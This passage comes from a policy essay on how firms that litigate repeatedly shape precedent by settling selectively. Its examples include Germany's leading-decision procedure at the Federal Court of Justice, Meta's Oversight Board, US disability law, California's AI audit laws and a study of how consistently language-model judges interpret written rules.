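This was a useful precedent for claimants, who had been doing badly. heise online quotes a spokeswoman for Meta, Facebook's owner, as saying that German courts had dismissed more than 6,000 of these lawsuits. Before November 2024, Meta therefore seems to have been in roughly the position of the firm that, in the earlier arithmetic, wants no rulings because the law already favors it.

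But there is no public evidence that Meta paid anyone to withdraw. The claimants may have withdrawn because they expected to lose. Law firms that represent thousands of Facebook users are also repeat players, and a firm might drop a weak appeal to wait for a better test case. The parties to the last case might also have continued without the designation.

No later designation up to the end of 2026 is publicly known, although one in a less prominent dispute could easily have gone unnoticed. The government had expected about 25 leading decisions a year. In a scenario it admitted was fictional, each might spare 2,000 people or companies a lawsuit or an appeal. Schultz, who commented on the draft for the German Federal Bar, said any relief for the courts would depend on how many cases the court designated and how many others the lower courts paused.

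The Act may be working even though few uses of it are known. If parties know that the court can rule anyway, they may stop withdrawing appeals to avoid a ruling, and the court will rarely need its power. The government plans to review the Act after five years and suggested counting leading decisions as one measure. That count would be close to zero whether the Act deterred every tactical withdrawal or the court ignored it altogether. A better measure would be how many appeals in mass cases still end shortly before a hearing.

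### Settling one stage earlier

The procedure starts only when a case reaches the highest civil court. The Bundesrat complained that lower courts would have to decide many similar cases before then. It also expected the court to wait for several appeals so that it could choose a suitable one, which would give a company more time to settle.

Deloitte Legal pointed out the gap in a note on the draft, telling companies that there was "still room for litigation tactics". A company could decide not to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, or it could settle after the appeal but before the designation, as long as it analysed the papers quickly. This is ordinary legal advice, but it also comes close to describing playing for rules. A company that accepts a defeat in a regional appeal court has to pay one claimant but avoids a ruling that would influence courts throughout Germany.

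*Mehr Rechtssicherheit durch Leitentscheidungen des BGH*, a statement by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), suggested letting the Federal Court of Justice designate an appeal for a leading decision even after the appeal had ended. Parties could then no longer prevent designation by settling first, but they could still end a case before it reached that court. The Bundesrat wanted trial courts to be able to send questions directly to the Federal Court of Justice, but the government agreed only to consider this.

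The Netherlands already has such a system. Since July 2012, a Dutch civil court at any level has been able to put a question of law to the Supreme Court during a case. The lower court must need the answer to decide the case, and the answer must also matter to many similar claims or disputes. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court answered a trial court's questions about what a gas company owed people in Groningen whose homes had suffered earthquake damage. The parties can comment on the question but can't veto it, and the Supreme Court may invite comments from outsiders. If the parties settle before the Supreme Court answers, it may answer anyway.

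A Dutch company therefore has much less time to avoid a precedent. It can still settle before a judge decides to refer the question, and a busy judge may never refer it. One drawback of early referral is that the Supreme Court may have to answer a question before lower courts have learned which facts matter.

### Who controls a lawsuit

German civil procedure normally lets the parties decide whether to start a case, what to claim and when to stop. Bitkom argued that the new procedure clearly violated this principle, and banks feared "massive" interference with it, according to the Lobbyregister's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim BGH* (2024). Insurers were also critical, although they have interests on both sides. They are often defendants in mass cases but also sell the legal expenses insurance that pays for many of the claims, according to the GDV's *Stellungnahme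 zum Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim BGH*.

The government answered that appeals to the Federal Court of Justice exist mainly to develop the law and keep it consistent. The parties also keep control of everything that concerns only them, because a leading decision can't reopen their settlement. This is a good answer to concerns about the settlement money, but a company with thousands of similar contracts can no longer prevent a ruling by paying to settle. The main disagreement is over whether it was ever entitled to do so.

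In practice, the side with less interest in the rule may stop arguing once it has settled. The gym member has her money, but the chain still cares about the answer and can keep sending the court arguments. Under the draft, the fee for the appeal already covers her lawyer's work on the leading decision, so the lawyer has little reason to do more. The court might then answer the question after hearing mostly from the company. The vzbv wanted consumer organisations to have at least two months to submit their views. The court has to publish its questions, which the government considered a constitutional duty that the Act did not need to repeat. However, the Act does not give outsiders a right to reply.

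The procedure might also discourage settlement, since a company has less reason to pay for one if the court can rule anyway. The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Bonner Mall*, the 1994 case that Albiston cites. A lender had lost a bankruptcy dispute in an appeals court, and the parties settled after the Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. The lender then asked the justices to erase the ruling against it. One argument for erasing it was that this would encourage parties to settle.

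The justices refused, and Antonin Scalia wrote for the court that precedents are valuable to the legal community as a whole and do not belong only to the litigants. The lender had also chosen to settle, and so had given up its chance to overturn the ruling. He thought that letting parties erase rulings could either encourage or discourage settlement. A party that knows it can erase a defeat later may gamble on a ruling when it would otherwise have settled at the start.

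*Bonner Mall* protects only existing rulings. The German procedure also covers cases that settle before a ruling, but only in the highest court and only after the case has been designated for a leading decision.

### Deciding a tenth of the settled claims

In the earlier example, the property firm settled half of the householders' claims and fought the other half. The settled claims had a 75% chance of success on average, and the others 25%. Suppose a tribunal for AI agents could also decide settled claims, and picked a random tenth of them. For every 100 claims, the tribunal would decide the 50 that the firm fought and 5 of the 50 that the firm settled. On average, claimants would win 12.5 of the 50 and 3.75 of the 5, or about 30% of the 55 decided claims.

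The table extends this to larger samples, with trials that cost almost nothing. The last column is for a claim with a 0.7 chance of winning, which the householder would settle for 7.

| Share of settled claims that the tribunal decides | Share of rulings that claimants win | Firm's average gain from precedent, per claim | Most the firm will pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25 | 47 |
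| A tenth | About 30% | 22.5 | 43 |
| Half | About 42% | 12.5 | 27 |
| All | 50% | 0 | 7 |

The firm would pay up to 47 if settling guaranteed that the tribunal would not rule, because a trial would cost it 7 for the claim and 40 in expected damage to the rule. If the tribunal decides a tenth of settled claims, settling with the householder removes only nine-tenths of that 40, so the firm offers at most 43. If the tribunal decides them all, the firm has no reason to pay more than the 7 the claim is worth.

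The concern that this procedure discourages settlement is therefore only partly right in this example. As long as some settled claims end without a ruling, the firm and the householder still settle whenever her chance of winning is at least 0.5, but she may get much less. If trials cost something and the tribunal decides every settled claim at no cost to the parties, they settle all the claims worth bringing, including weak ones, to avoid the expense of a trial. Today's householders with strong claims lose the extra money the firm used to pay to avoid a ruling, while later householders gain a fairer set of precedents.

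A sample of one in ten could have a much larger effect than the table suggests if many claims raise the same question, because the arithmetic treats each claim as a separate chance to change the rule. If 20 householders settle claims about the same kind of message, and the tribunal decides each one with a probability of 0.1, there is an 88% chance that it decides at least one. Paying any single householder would then do little to keep the question open. The property firm would be especially exposed to this because its agents would probably behave alike with thousands of people, though no tribunal has tested this.

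Choosing cases deliberately, as the German court does, could work with even fewer cases than random sampling. In the model by Dutz and colleagues, the firm moved the line by winning at 0.49 and then had to settle with every householder just above 0.5. A tribunal that noticed the gap in rulings there could pick the settled dispute at 0.51, which a random sample would probably miss. But the tribunal would need to know which disputes the firm had settled, and if it chose badly, it could skew the rules itself.

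The firm's best response would be to settle before the tribunal could designate a case. Companies in Germany can do this by settling before a case reaches the Federal Court of Justice. The property firm might have its agents offer money as soon as a householder seemed unhappy, before any complaint was filed. Using human staff for this would be expensive across thousands of conversations, but using AI agents might cost little more than the payments. A tribunal could limit this by requiring the firm to report complaints as soon as its agents received them, and by reserving the right to rule on any of them.

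## Meta's Oversight Board: a tribunal that picks its cases

Meta's Oversight Board already has much of this power. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave it up. It chooses its own cases and has ruled on a dispute after Meta gave the user what they had asked for. Meta funds the Board and is a party to every case. The disputes are about what people post, so any lesson for a tribunal for AI agents is an inference.

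Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make such important decisions about speech alone.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post has to go through Meta's own appeals first. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, the person who posted it or someone who reported it then has 15 days to ask the Board for a review (Oversight Board, 2025). A person without an active Facebook or Instagram account can't appeal, even if the post is about them.

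Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult, but the Board may refuse them. The Board originally had to accept Meta's urgent referrals, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*, but its co-chairs can now turn those down too.

A committee of at least three Board members selects cases by majority vote, and the full Board can override its choices. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), the committee looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. Neither the user nor Meta has a general veto over selection, although some cases are ineligible for legal reasons. A panel of five members, normally assigned at random, then decides each case. The other members see the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel.

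The Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, including 8 from Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. It issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* shows that the Board took four of the seven cases Meta referred in the second half of the year. Difficult cases probably suit the Board's criteria, but Meta still has a far better chance than a user of getting a question answered when it wants to.

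The Board decided too few cases to rely on random sampling. If it had drawn 65 of the cases from 2024 at random, a question that came up in 100 of that year's cases would have had about a 1% chance of being included.

### What Meta has to do afterwards

Under the charter, panels should treat earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. The decisions are therefore precedents, though panels are freer to depart from them than a lower court is to depart from a higher court's binding rulings.

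Meta must carry out the Board's decision about a post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical content in a parallel context, but it acts on that content only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can add policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. In Galanter's terms, Meta is bound by the tangible part of the outcome but has to agree to much of the rule part before it takes effect.

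### The breast-cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image about the signs of breast cancer as part of a national awareness campaign. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook's rules allowed this for breast cancer awareness, but a program trained to detect nudity missed the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image, and removed the post. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Board, which selected the case on 1 December, according to Meta. Facebook then restored the post.

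Facebook asked the Oversight Board to decline *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It argued that the charter required a disagreement between the user and Facebook, and that there no longer was one. The Board replied that the disagreement had to exist only when the user finished Facebook's internal appeals.

The Board also had practical reasons to continue. Restoring the post in December could not make up for its absence during the October campaign. A decision could affect identical posts by other people, and the user was entitled to a full explanation. If Facebook could end a case by correcting an error the Board had pointed out, the Board would become part of the company's internal process and lose some of its independence.

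Facebook now admitted that the removal was wrong, but it had also wanted the Board to consider only that outcome and not how it happened. The Board considered both. In January 2021 it overturned the removal and recommended that Facebook tell users when software had moderated their posts, let them appeal to a human in certain cases, and improve its detection of text in images. Outsiders could comment before the decision, and Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021) argued in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that the removal was not an isolated incident.

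If the Board had agreed to drop the case, the outcome would have been much like a settlement that avoids a precedent, because the user would have had the post back without a ruling that others could cite. But there is no evidence that Facebook restored the post to avoid a precedent. It said it had learned of the error only through the Board, and it publicly welcomed the review. Its request to drop the case is more suspicious, though a company might also think that reviewing an admitted mistake was a poor use of the Board's time.

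Unlike a settlement, a concession doesn't need the other side's consent. In the earlier arithmetic, the property firm would pay up to 47 to settle a strong claim worth 10. If it could end the case by conceding the claim, it would never pay more than 10. A householder could not force a public ruling by refusing to settle, and neither could a pool of householders who had agreed to refuse settlements. A tribunal that let firms end cases this way would protect later householders even less than one that only allowed settlements.

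Conceding is even easier for Meta, because restoring a post takes almost no effort. If conceding ended a case, Meta could prevent a ruling on almost any removal. The Oversight Board has continued to claim authority over cases after Meta concedes. In February 2022, Meta restored a post that reported on an organisation it had designated as dangerous and reversed the penalties against the page's administrator, but the Board still asserted its authority to review the removal.

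### Summary decisions

After the Board's selection committee shortlists a case, Meta sometimes finds that its decision was a mistake and reverses it. Meta had done this about 80 times by February 2023, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* (2023).

The Board then introduced summary decisions for these cases. A panel publishes a short account of Meta's mistaken original decision and its reversal, without a vote of the full Board. The charter gives precedential value to "any prior board decisions", but the Board states in its summary decisions that these have none.

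Meta therefore can't be sure of ending a case by reversing its own decision, but the reversal may lead to a short notice instead of a possible precedent. The committee decides which, and it can still ask for a full decision, as it did in the breast-cancer case. It also has to leave many reversals unexamined. The Board counts 31 summary decisions among its 65 decisions for 2024, while Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* counts only 19.

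A full decision might add little when Meta has misapplied a clear rule to one post, but it would be more useful when the same kind of mistake keeps happening. In one summary case, Meta removed a video about breast self-examination nine years after a user posted it on Facebook, then accepted that the exception for breast cancer awareness covered it. The user told the Oversight Board that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened". One mistake doesn't prove that Meta ignored the earlier ruling, because Meta moderates an enormous number of posts. But even a hundred summary decisions about similar mistakes would set no precedent on the system that caused them.

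### Power moves to whoever selects

Because the Board selects its own cases, Meta can't keep a question away from it by paying one user. But the Board can decline any number of cases, like the litigator in Shahshahani's model, so it matters a great deal who its members are. Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to select the other original members. The Board now proposes new members, but trustees appoint them, and Meta appoints the trustees. The trustees can't remove a member over a content decision.

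Meta can also still choose a test case. Under the June 2025 bylaws, users could appeal decisions about individual posts and comments but not the loss of an account. Meta could refer other kinds of case, and it referred the one that led to the Board's first ruling on account bans. In that ruling, which MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reported on 4 June 2026, the Board upheld the ban. The account had 70,000 followers and had posted threats against a journalist, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*.

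A company that wanted a favorable first precedent would probably pick facts like these. Many users complain that Meta banned them without an explanation or an appeal, and one of their cases might have gone worse for the company. But Meta may simply have wanted guidance on a serious problem, and its choice of case did not keep the wider complaints out of the Board's review. The Board received more than 750 public comments, criticized Meta's procedures for banning accounts and announced that it would take more cases of this kind.

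### Facts, policies and money

The Board also depends on Meta for much of what it knows. Meta supplies the history of each case and the reasons for its decision, while the user can submit a statement. The panel can consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information, but Meta may refuse if it decides the information isn't reasonably required, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. In the breast-cancer case, the Board learned from Facebook that software alone had removed the post, and could hardly have made its recommendations about automation without knowing this.

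A tribunal could respond to missing evidence by ruling against the company that withheld it. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that the Board's trust created to hear disputes with several platforms, decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many of these default decisions, and in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content.

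A default helps the user, but it doesn't settle whether the platform applied its rules correctly. A firm that wanted to avoid a precedent might therefore withhold the facts and accept the loss. A tribunal for AI agents could prevent this by assuming the householder's account was true and writing a full ruling on that basis.

Meta also writes the policies that the Board interprets. It can change a policy if it dislikes the Board's interpretation, so an unfavorable precedent threatens it less than one from an ordinary court would. This gives Meta less reason to use cases before the Board to shape precedent, but it makes the Board's precedents less secure for users. Meta can amend the bylaws on who may appeal and what they may appeal, but it must consult the Board and get the trustees' consent. The Board needs Meta's consent to change its procedure for reviewing cases.

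Meta funds the Board through a trust. It can't take back what it has paid in, and members' pay doesn't depend on how they rule, so the company has no easy way to punish a single decision. But it decides how much to contribute next time. In 2024 it added $30 million, which was meant to fund the Board through 2027, and the Board made budget cuts the same year. Researchers would struggle to measure whether this dependence affects the rulings. Every case before the Board involves Meta, so they can't compare it with businesses that appear only occasionally, as Chandrasekher and Horton could in consumer arbitration. A levy like Ruan's would keep a tribunal for AI agents from relying on one firm.

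### How often Meta follows the recommendations

The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. Its annual report gives the status of 315 of them.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reported progress | 89 |
| Meta claimed to have done it, or to do it already, without published evidence | 47 |
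| Meta declined it, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

The Board's headline figure of 74% includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Meta's figure of 80% also includes recommendations that the company is only assessing. Published information shows full implementation of 19% of recommendations, or 34% including partial implementation. The true share could be higher, since Meta may have made changes without publishing evidence of them.

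Recommendations about policy seem to take longest. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 8 of 16 transparency recommendations as complete, but only 6 of 43 policy recommendations. Most of the others were in progress, and some may have been too recent for Meta to finish.

Some recommendations have had visible effects; Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 after one of them. But the Board was still dissatisfied with Meta's deepfake rules in September 2026, when it ruled on two AI-generated videos of real women. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta removed one of the videos only after the Board got involved and had not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on AI labels.

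### The Board at the end of 2026

The Board also tried to influence decisions outside its cases through statements that don't bind Meta. On 9 September 2026, Meta announced that it was testing Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. It hoped the notes would eventually replace its professional fact-checkers there. In a statement dated the next day, the Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. In October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued another statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and other election content.

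At the end of 2026, the Board could therefore require Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but not to change a policy. Unless Meta has added more money since its 2024 contribution, the Board has about a year of funding left.

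## Replacing case law with written rules: American disability law

Congress, like Meta, can rewrite a rule when it dislikes a tribunal's interpretation. In 2008 it overrode several Supreme Court rulings on who counts as disabled. Those rulings had favored employers, and large employers are repeat players.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids employers to discriminate against qualified people with disabilities and often requires employers to adapt jobs for them. It defines a disability as an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. The definition also covers people who have a record of such an impairment, or whose employer regards them as having one. According to the Great Lakes ADA Center (2018), Congress took this definition from a 1973 law and meant it to be broad. But Congress didn't say how severe a limit had to be to count as substantial, so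 judges had to work that out case by case, as a tribunal would with "undue pressure".

### Glasses and assembly lines

In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), twin sisters applied to become airline pilots. They were severely short-sighted but saw normally with glasses, and United rejected them because of their uncorrected eyesight. The Supreme Court held that judges should take glasses or medication into account when deciding whether someone is disabled, so the sisters were not. It noted that Congress had counted 43 million disabled Americans, far too few to include everyone who wears glasses. After this ruling, an employer could dismiss a woman for having epilepsy and then argue that the Act did not protect her because medication controlled her condition.

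*Toyota v. Williams* (2002) concerned Ella Williams, who developed carpal tunnel syndrome while working on an assembly line. An appeals court found her disabled because she couldn't do the repetitive manual work. Toyota took the case to the Supreme Court, which held that an impairment counts as a disability only if it prevents or severely restricts activities central to most people's daily lives, such as bathing or brushing one's teeth.

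A worker also had to be qualified for the job. As Hoffman (2008) describes in *Settling the Matter*, a judge might decide that a worker couldn't do the job if she stressed how serious her condition was, or that she wasn't disabled if she stressed how well she coped.

### Why employers won so often

The legal scholar Ruth Colker reported in 1999 that employers had won 94% of ADA cases in the federal district courts and 84% of the appeals brought by workers who had lost. She warned that published opinions might have skewed her figures, but she thought unpublished trial court rulings would favor employers even more.

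Annual surveys by the American Bar Association, which Hoffman summarises, put workers' success rate at 7.9% for 1992 to 1997 and 2% in 2003. The surveys excluded rulings that only let a worker's case continue. Most of the gap between workers' and employers' success rates existed before *Sutton*, so the ruling can't have caused that part.

One explanation is selective settlement, which Albiston had noticed in family leave cases. Hoffman cites an estimate that 61% of ADA employment suits in federal court settled. She also describes surveys in which employers granted many requests for changes to a job before any formal dispute. If employers agreed to most reasonable requests, judges would have seen mainly the unreasonable ones.

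But employers could also settle claims under other laws. In a study of age discrimination suits that Hoffman cites, about 58% settled, nearly the same share as under the ADA. Workers won 8.7% of all the suits, or more than 20% of those that didn't settle, which is over three times their success rate in Colker's district court cases. The comparison is rough, because the age study covered suits in general while Colker used published opinions, and different kinds of claims may have settled under the two laws even though the rates were similar. Still, settlement alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

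Colker's later research gives another reason to examine the judges' role. The 1973 law, which applies to organisations that receive federal money, used the same definition of disability as the ADA. According to Ohio State University's *Federal appeals courts hostile to employment discrimination suits under ADA*, defendants won 64.9% of employment appeals under the 1973 law before 1994 and 87.5% from 1994 onwards. Since the definition hadn't changed, judges had probably become stricter. The kinds of claim may also have changed, because workers could now sue under the ADA instead. Employers also had more reason to choose carefully which appeals to fight, because a ruling under the old law could now influence ADA cases.

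Hoffman reports a suggestion that judges were uncomfortable making employers pay to accommodate conditions they hadn't caused. That would explain why ADA claimants did worse than other workers.

*Sutton* and *Toyota* are weak evidence that employers were playing for rules. United had won in the lower courts, so it had little reason to settle. Toyota had won in the trial court but lost on the definition of disability when Williams appealed. Its decision to keep fighting fits the earlier calculation, in which a firm with the law against it fights almost every case, but any employer that thought a claim was unjustified might also have fought on. Selective settlement probably contributed to employers' high win rate, but judges' views explain more of the narrow definition.

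### What Congress changed

The ADA Amendments Act took effect on 1 January 2009. It kept the words "substantially limits" but told courts how to interpret them.

| Question | The courts' answer before 2009 | The 2008 Act |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly should judges read the definition? | As a demanding standard | In favor of broad coverage |
| Do medication and other aids count against the worker? | Yes | No, except for ordinary glasses and contact lenses |
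| Which activities matter? | Those central to most people's daily lives | A longer list, including bodily functions such as digestion |
| What about a condition that comes and goes? | Often not a disability | A disability if it would be one when active |
| What if the employer only believes someone is disabled? | It must believe that the condition is substantially limiting | Any impairment is enough, unless it is minor and short-lived |

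Congress also deleted the figure of 43 million. It left part of *Sutton* in place, so the sisters' glasses would still count against a finding that they were disabled, but a separate provision requires an employer that tests uncorrected eyesight to show that the test is related to the job. A court that overruled *Sutton* could have reached a similar result for pilots, but it would have had to wait for other cases to address epilepsy or cancer in remission.

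The correction was slow. The new law came nine and a half years after *Sutton* and did not help workers already dismissed. The responsible federal agency did not publish its final regulations until 25 March 2011 (Federal Bar Association, 2011), and the first written rulings on summary judgment were just starting to appear that year.

### Before and after in the same courts

Because the new Act wasn't retroactive, judges applied both versions of the law for several years. Befort used this overlap as a natural experiment in *An Empirical Analysis of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (2013). He examined all reported federal summary judgment rulings in ADA employment cases from January 2010 to April 2013, and recorded whether the judge found the worker disabled and qualified.

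Employers won a significantly smaller proportion of rulings on whether the worker had a disability under the new Act. But judges ruled more often on whether the worker was qualified, and became more likely to decide that she wasn't. Workers gained more on disability than they lost on qualification. Befort took the losses as a sign that judges were still uneasy about disability claims.

His design largely rules out a change in the judges as the reason for the difference, because the same courts decided both kinds of case. But a change in the claims could still explain it. Some workers who would once have lost on the definition now reached the next question, and they may have been less qualified on average. Employers may also have started settling claims they would once have fought.

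The statute itself gives employers an advantage in disputes over who is qualified. Judges must consider the employer's own view of which tasks are essential, and a job description written before the employer advertises the job counts as evidence, according to another brief from the Great Lakes ADA Center. A large employer can draft those descriptions with future lawsuits in mind.

Bradbury and Jacobson (2013), in *A New Era of Protection Against Disability Discrimination*, concluded that the amendments "may promise much but deliver more of the same". Widiss (2015) has studied how courts keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. *Explaining “Not Disabled” Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA* (2019) examines why judges were still finding some claimants not disabled a decade after the amendments.

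The amendments also left the settlement problem in place. In Cox (2019), a study of claims that employers had failed to accommodate workers under the new Act, workers who won at summary judgment or another early stage had a better than 72% chance of settling. Congress had made these early wins easier to get, but most of the workers who got them settled before a final ruling.

### When a written rule does better

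Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez compared case law with statutes in *Case Law versus Statute Law* (2008). In their model, judges have different preferences but precedent partly restrains them, so each ruling moves the law only a little and the judges' biases tend to cancel out over time. A statute depends on whoever holds power when it passes. Case law can therefore do better than statutes in the long run, even if legislators represent the public better than individual judges do.

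A simplified version of the pressure example shows why. Suppose the best position for the line is 0.5, and each ruling moves the line a tenth of the way towards the judge's own preference. The judges' preferences average 0.5 but typically differ from it by 0.2. After many rulings, the line typically stays within about 0.05 of the best position. A legislature that set the line once, and whose preference typically differed from 0.5 by half as much as a judge's, would typically miss by 0.1.

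This advantage depends on two conditions. First, the best line has to stay where it is. If new technology suddenly moved it, ten rulings would move the legal line only about 65% of the way to the new position, while a legislature could move it all the way at once. Second, the judges who rule must be a fair sample. If the property firm settled whenever it drew an unfriendly judge, and the remaining judges preferred 0.65 on average, the legal line would move to 0.65 and stay there until a written rule changed it, however many more rulings followed.

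Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares costs instead. Working out what a law requires in advance makes the law more expensive to write, while leaving that work until later makes it more expensive to follow and apply. Doing the work in advance makes more sense the more often a situation comes up. Suppose it costs 10,000 to research and write a limit of two contacts a month, while the phrase "undue pressure" costs people an extra 2 each time they interpret it. The written limit is cheaper after 5,000 occasions, a number that thousands of agents could reach in a day.

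For rare conduct, such as an agent contacting a householder's employer, it may be cheaper to wait for a dispute than to write a rule in advance. Kaplow also recognised that a precedent can turn a vague standard into something more like a rule. The tribunal then works out the law once, as a legislature would, but using only the facts the parties present.

### The same firms can lobby

A firm that can shape precedents in a tribunal can also lobby the people who would replace those precedents with written rules, and it might have more success with lobbying. Suppose a permissive rule is worth 100 to the firm and costs 1,500 future householders a total of 150, or 0.1 each. The firm would spend up to 100 on lobbying, but no householder acting alone would spend more than 0.1.

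Einer Elhauge's *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991) argues that interest groups influence courts as well as legislatures, and that the groups best organised for lobbying are often the best organised for litigation. Elhauge was replying to scholars who wanted American judges to strike down more statutes because lobbyists had too much influence over legislators. A householder with 0.1 at stake won't pay for lobbying or for a test case. Lobbying is therefore not enough of a reason to prefer courts, and by the same logic, playing for rules is not enough of a reason to prefer legislation.

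A firm can keep a question from a tribunal by paying one householder, but a legislature can take up the question without a claimant. Lobbyists, however, can meet legislators privately and donate to their campaigns, while a judge normally has to hear both sides. A firm also needs a series of favorable cases to move a legal line through precedent, but a single clause in a statute could move it. If the law already suits the firm, the firm only has to stop the legislature from changing it.

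Employers helped to shape the 2008 Act. *The ADA Amendments Act of 2008*, by Feldblum, Barry and Benfer, describes the drafting from the viewpoint of people involved in it. An earlier bill would have removed the words "substantially limits", but business groups objected and the negotiated version kept them. The final Act also exempts employers from having to accommodate someone they merely regard as disabled. Even so, it left disabled workers much better protected than they had been under *Sutton* and *Toyota*.

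They had national organisations with experienced lawyers to negotiate for them. The householders have nothing similar, so a legislature asked to define "undue pressure" might hear only from property firms. This is an inference from a single Act, and a consumer group might well take up the householders' cause if enough of them complained.

### OpenAI and California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One sponsor said industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

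OpenAI supported both laws. It also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The laws' requirements help explain that support. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the laws don't require AI companies to have an audit. They regulate the auditors, who must register from 2029 and may not audit a company if a financial interest would impair their judgment. A voluntary audit may help reduce a company's liability for harm, and a large developer can afford one more easily than a small competitor can.

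OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. At the end of September 2026, leading AI executives endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts that approach with California's. OpenAI's record on the three California bills is consistent with a company that welcomes written rules when they place little burden on it, and also with one that sincerely wants outside checks but thinks some bills are badly written. Neither reading means that OpenAI wrote the laws or that they are bad for the public.

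The industry also did not act as a single repeat player. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate set of Californian standards. Lobbying can also fail, as it did on 30 September, when Newsom signed a law against relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, despite opposition led by the business group CalChamber. A company that supports a mild law may also get a stricter one later. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed them up and consider tougher measures, including auditors stationed inside leading AI companies.

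The reduced liability could affect case law too. If courts treat a good audit as evidence that a company took reasonable care, fewer lawsuits will test what reasonable care means. Auditors, who are normally paid by the companies they assess, would then partly decide what it means.

### Five AI judges and 56 written rules

A written rule also has to mean the same thing to everyone who applies it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 56 rules adapted from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five language models judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

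For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. These rules are vaguer than a limit of two contacts a month, but about as vague as "undue pressure".

He and colleagues then tried two remedies similar to those legal systems use. The first was to tell every model how to interpret the rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when given no instruction, but the instructions that helped varied from rule to rule.

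The other remedy was to reword the rule. A single model judged each conversation 12 times, following a different interpretive instruction each time, and the researchers measured disagreement as

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of the 12 judgments that gave answer y. D is 0 when all 12 agree and, using logarithms to base 2, 1 when they split evenly between two answers. One dissenter among 12 gives about 0.41. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced D.

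| The original rule: a response must … | The reworded rule: a response must … | Average D before | Average D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property rights and so on | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and so on | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

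These are large improvements, measured on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used to choose the wording. But agreement may have increased partly because some of the new rules require less. For example, a response that never mentions torture satisfies a rule against condoning it, but not a rule that requires opposing it. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

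The experiment used 2024 and 2025 models and ordinary chatbot conversations rather than disputes between agents. Newer models might agree more often, but they could also agree on the wrong reading, since all five models in the study leaned towards broad interpretations on average. A tribunal that read "undue pressure" broadly would at least tend to favour the householders.

A repeat player can litigate any ambiguity left in a written rule. Congress found this with the phrase "substantially limits", and a firm could likewise litigate whether a message left with a neighbour counts as "contact".

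### Restating the pressure rule every two years

A tribunal could decide disputes, and a rule-making body could review the rulings at fixed intervals, write down those it agreed with and override the rest. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has long published Restatements that organise American case law, but it has no fixed timetable and courts don't have to follow its text.

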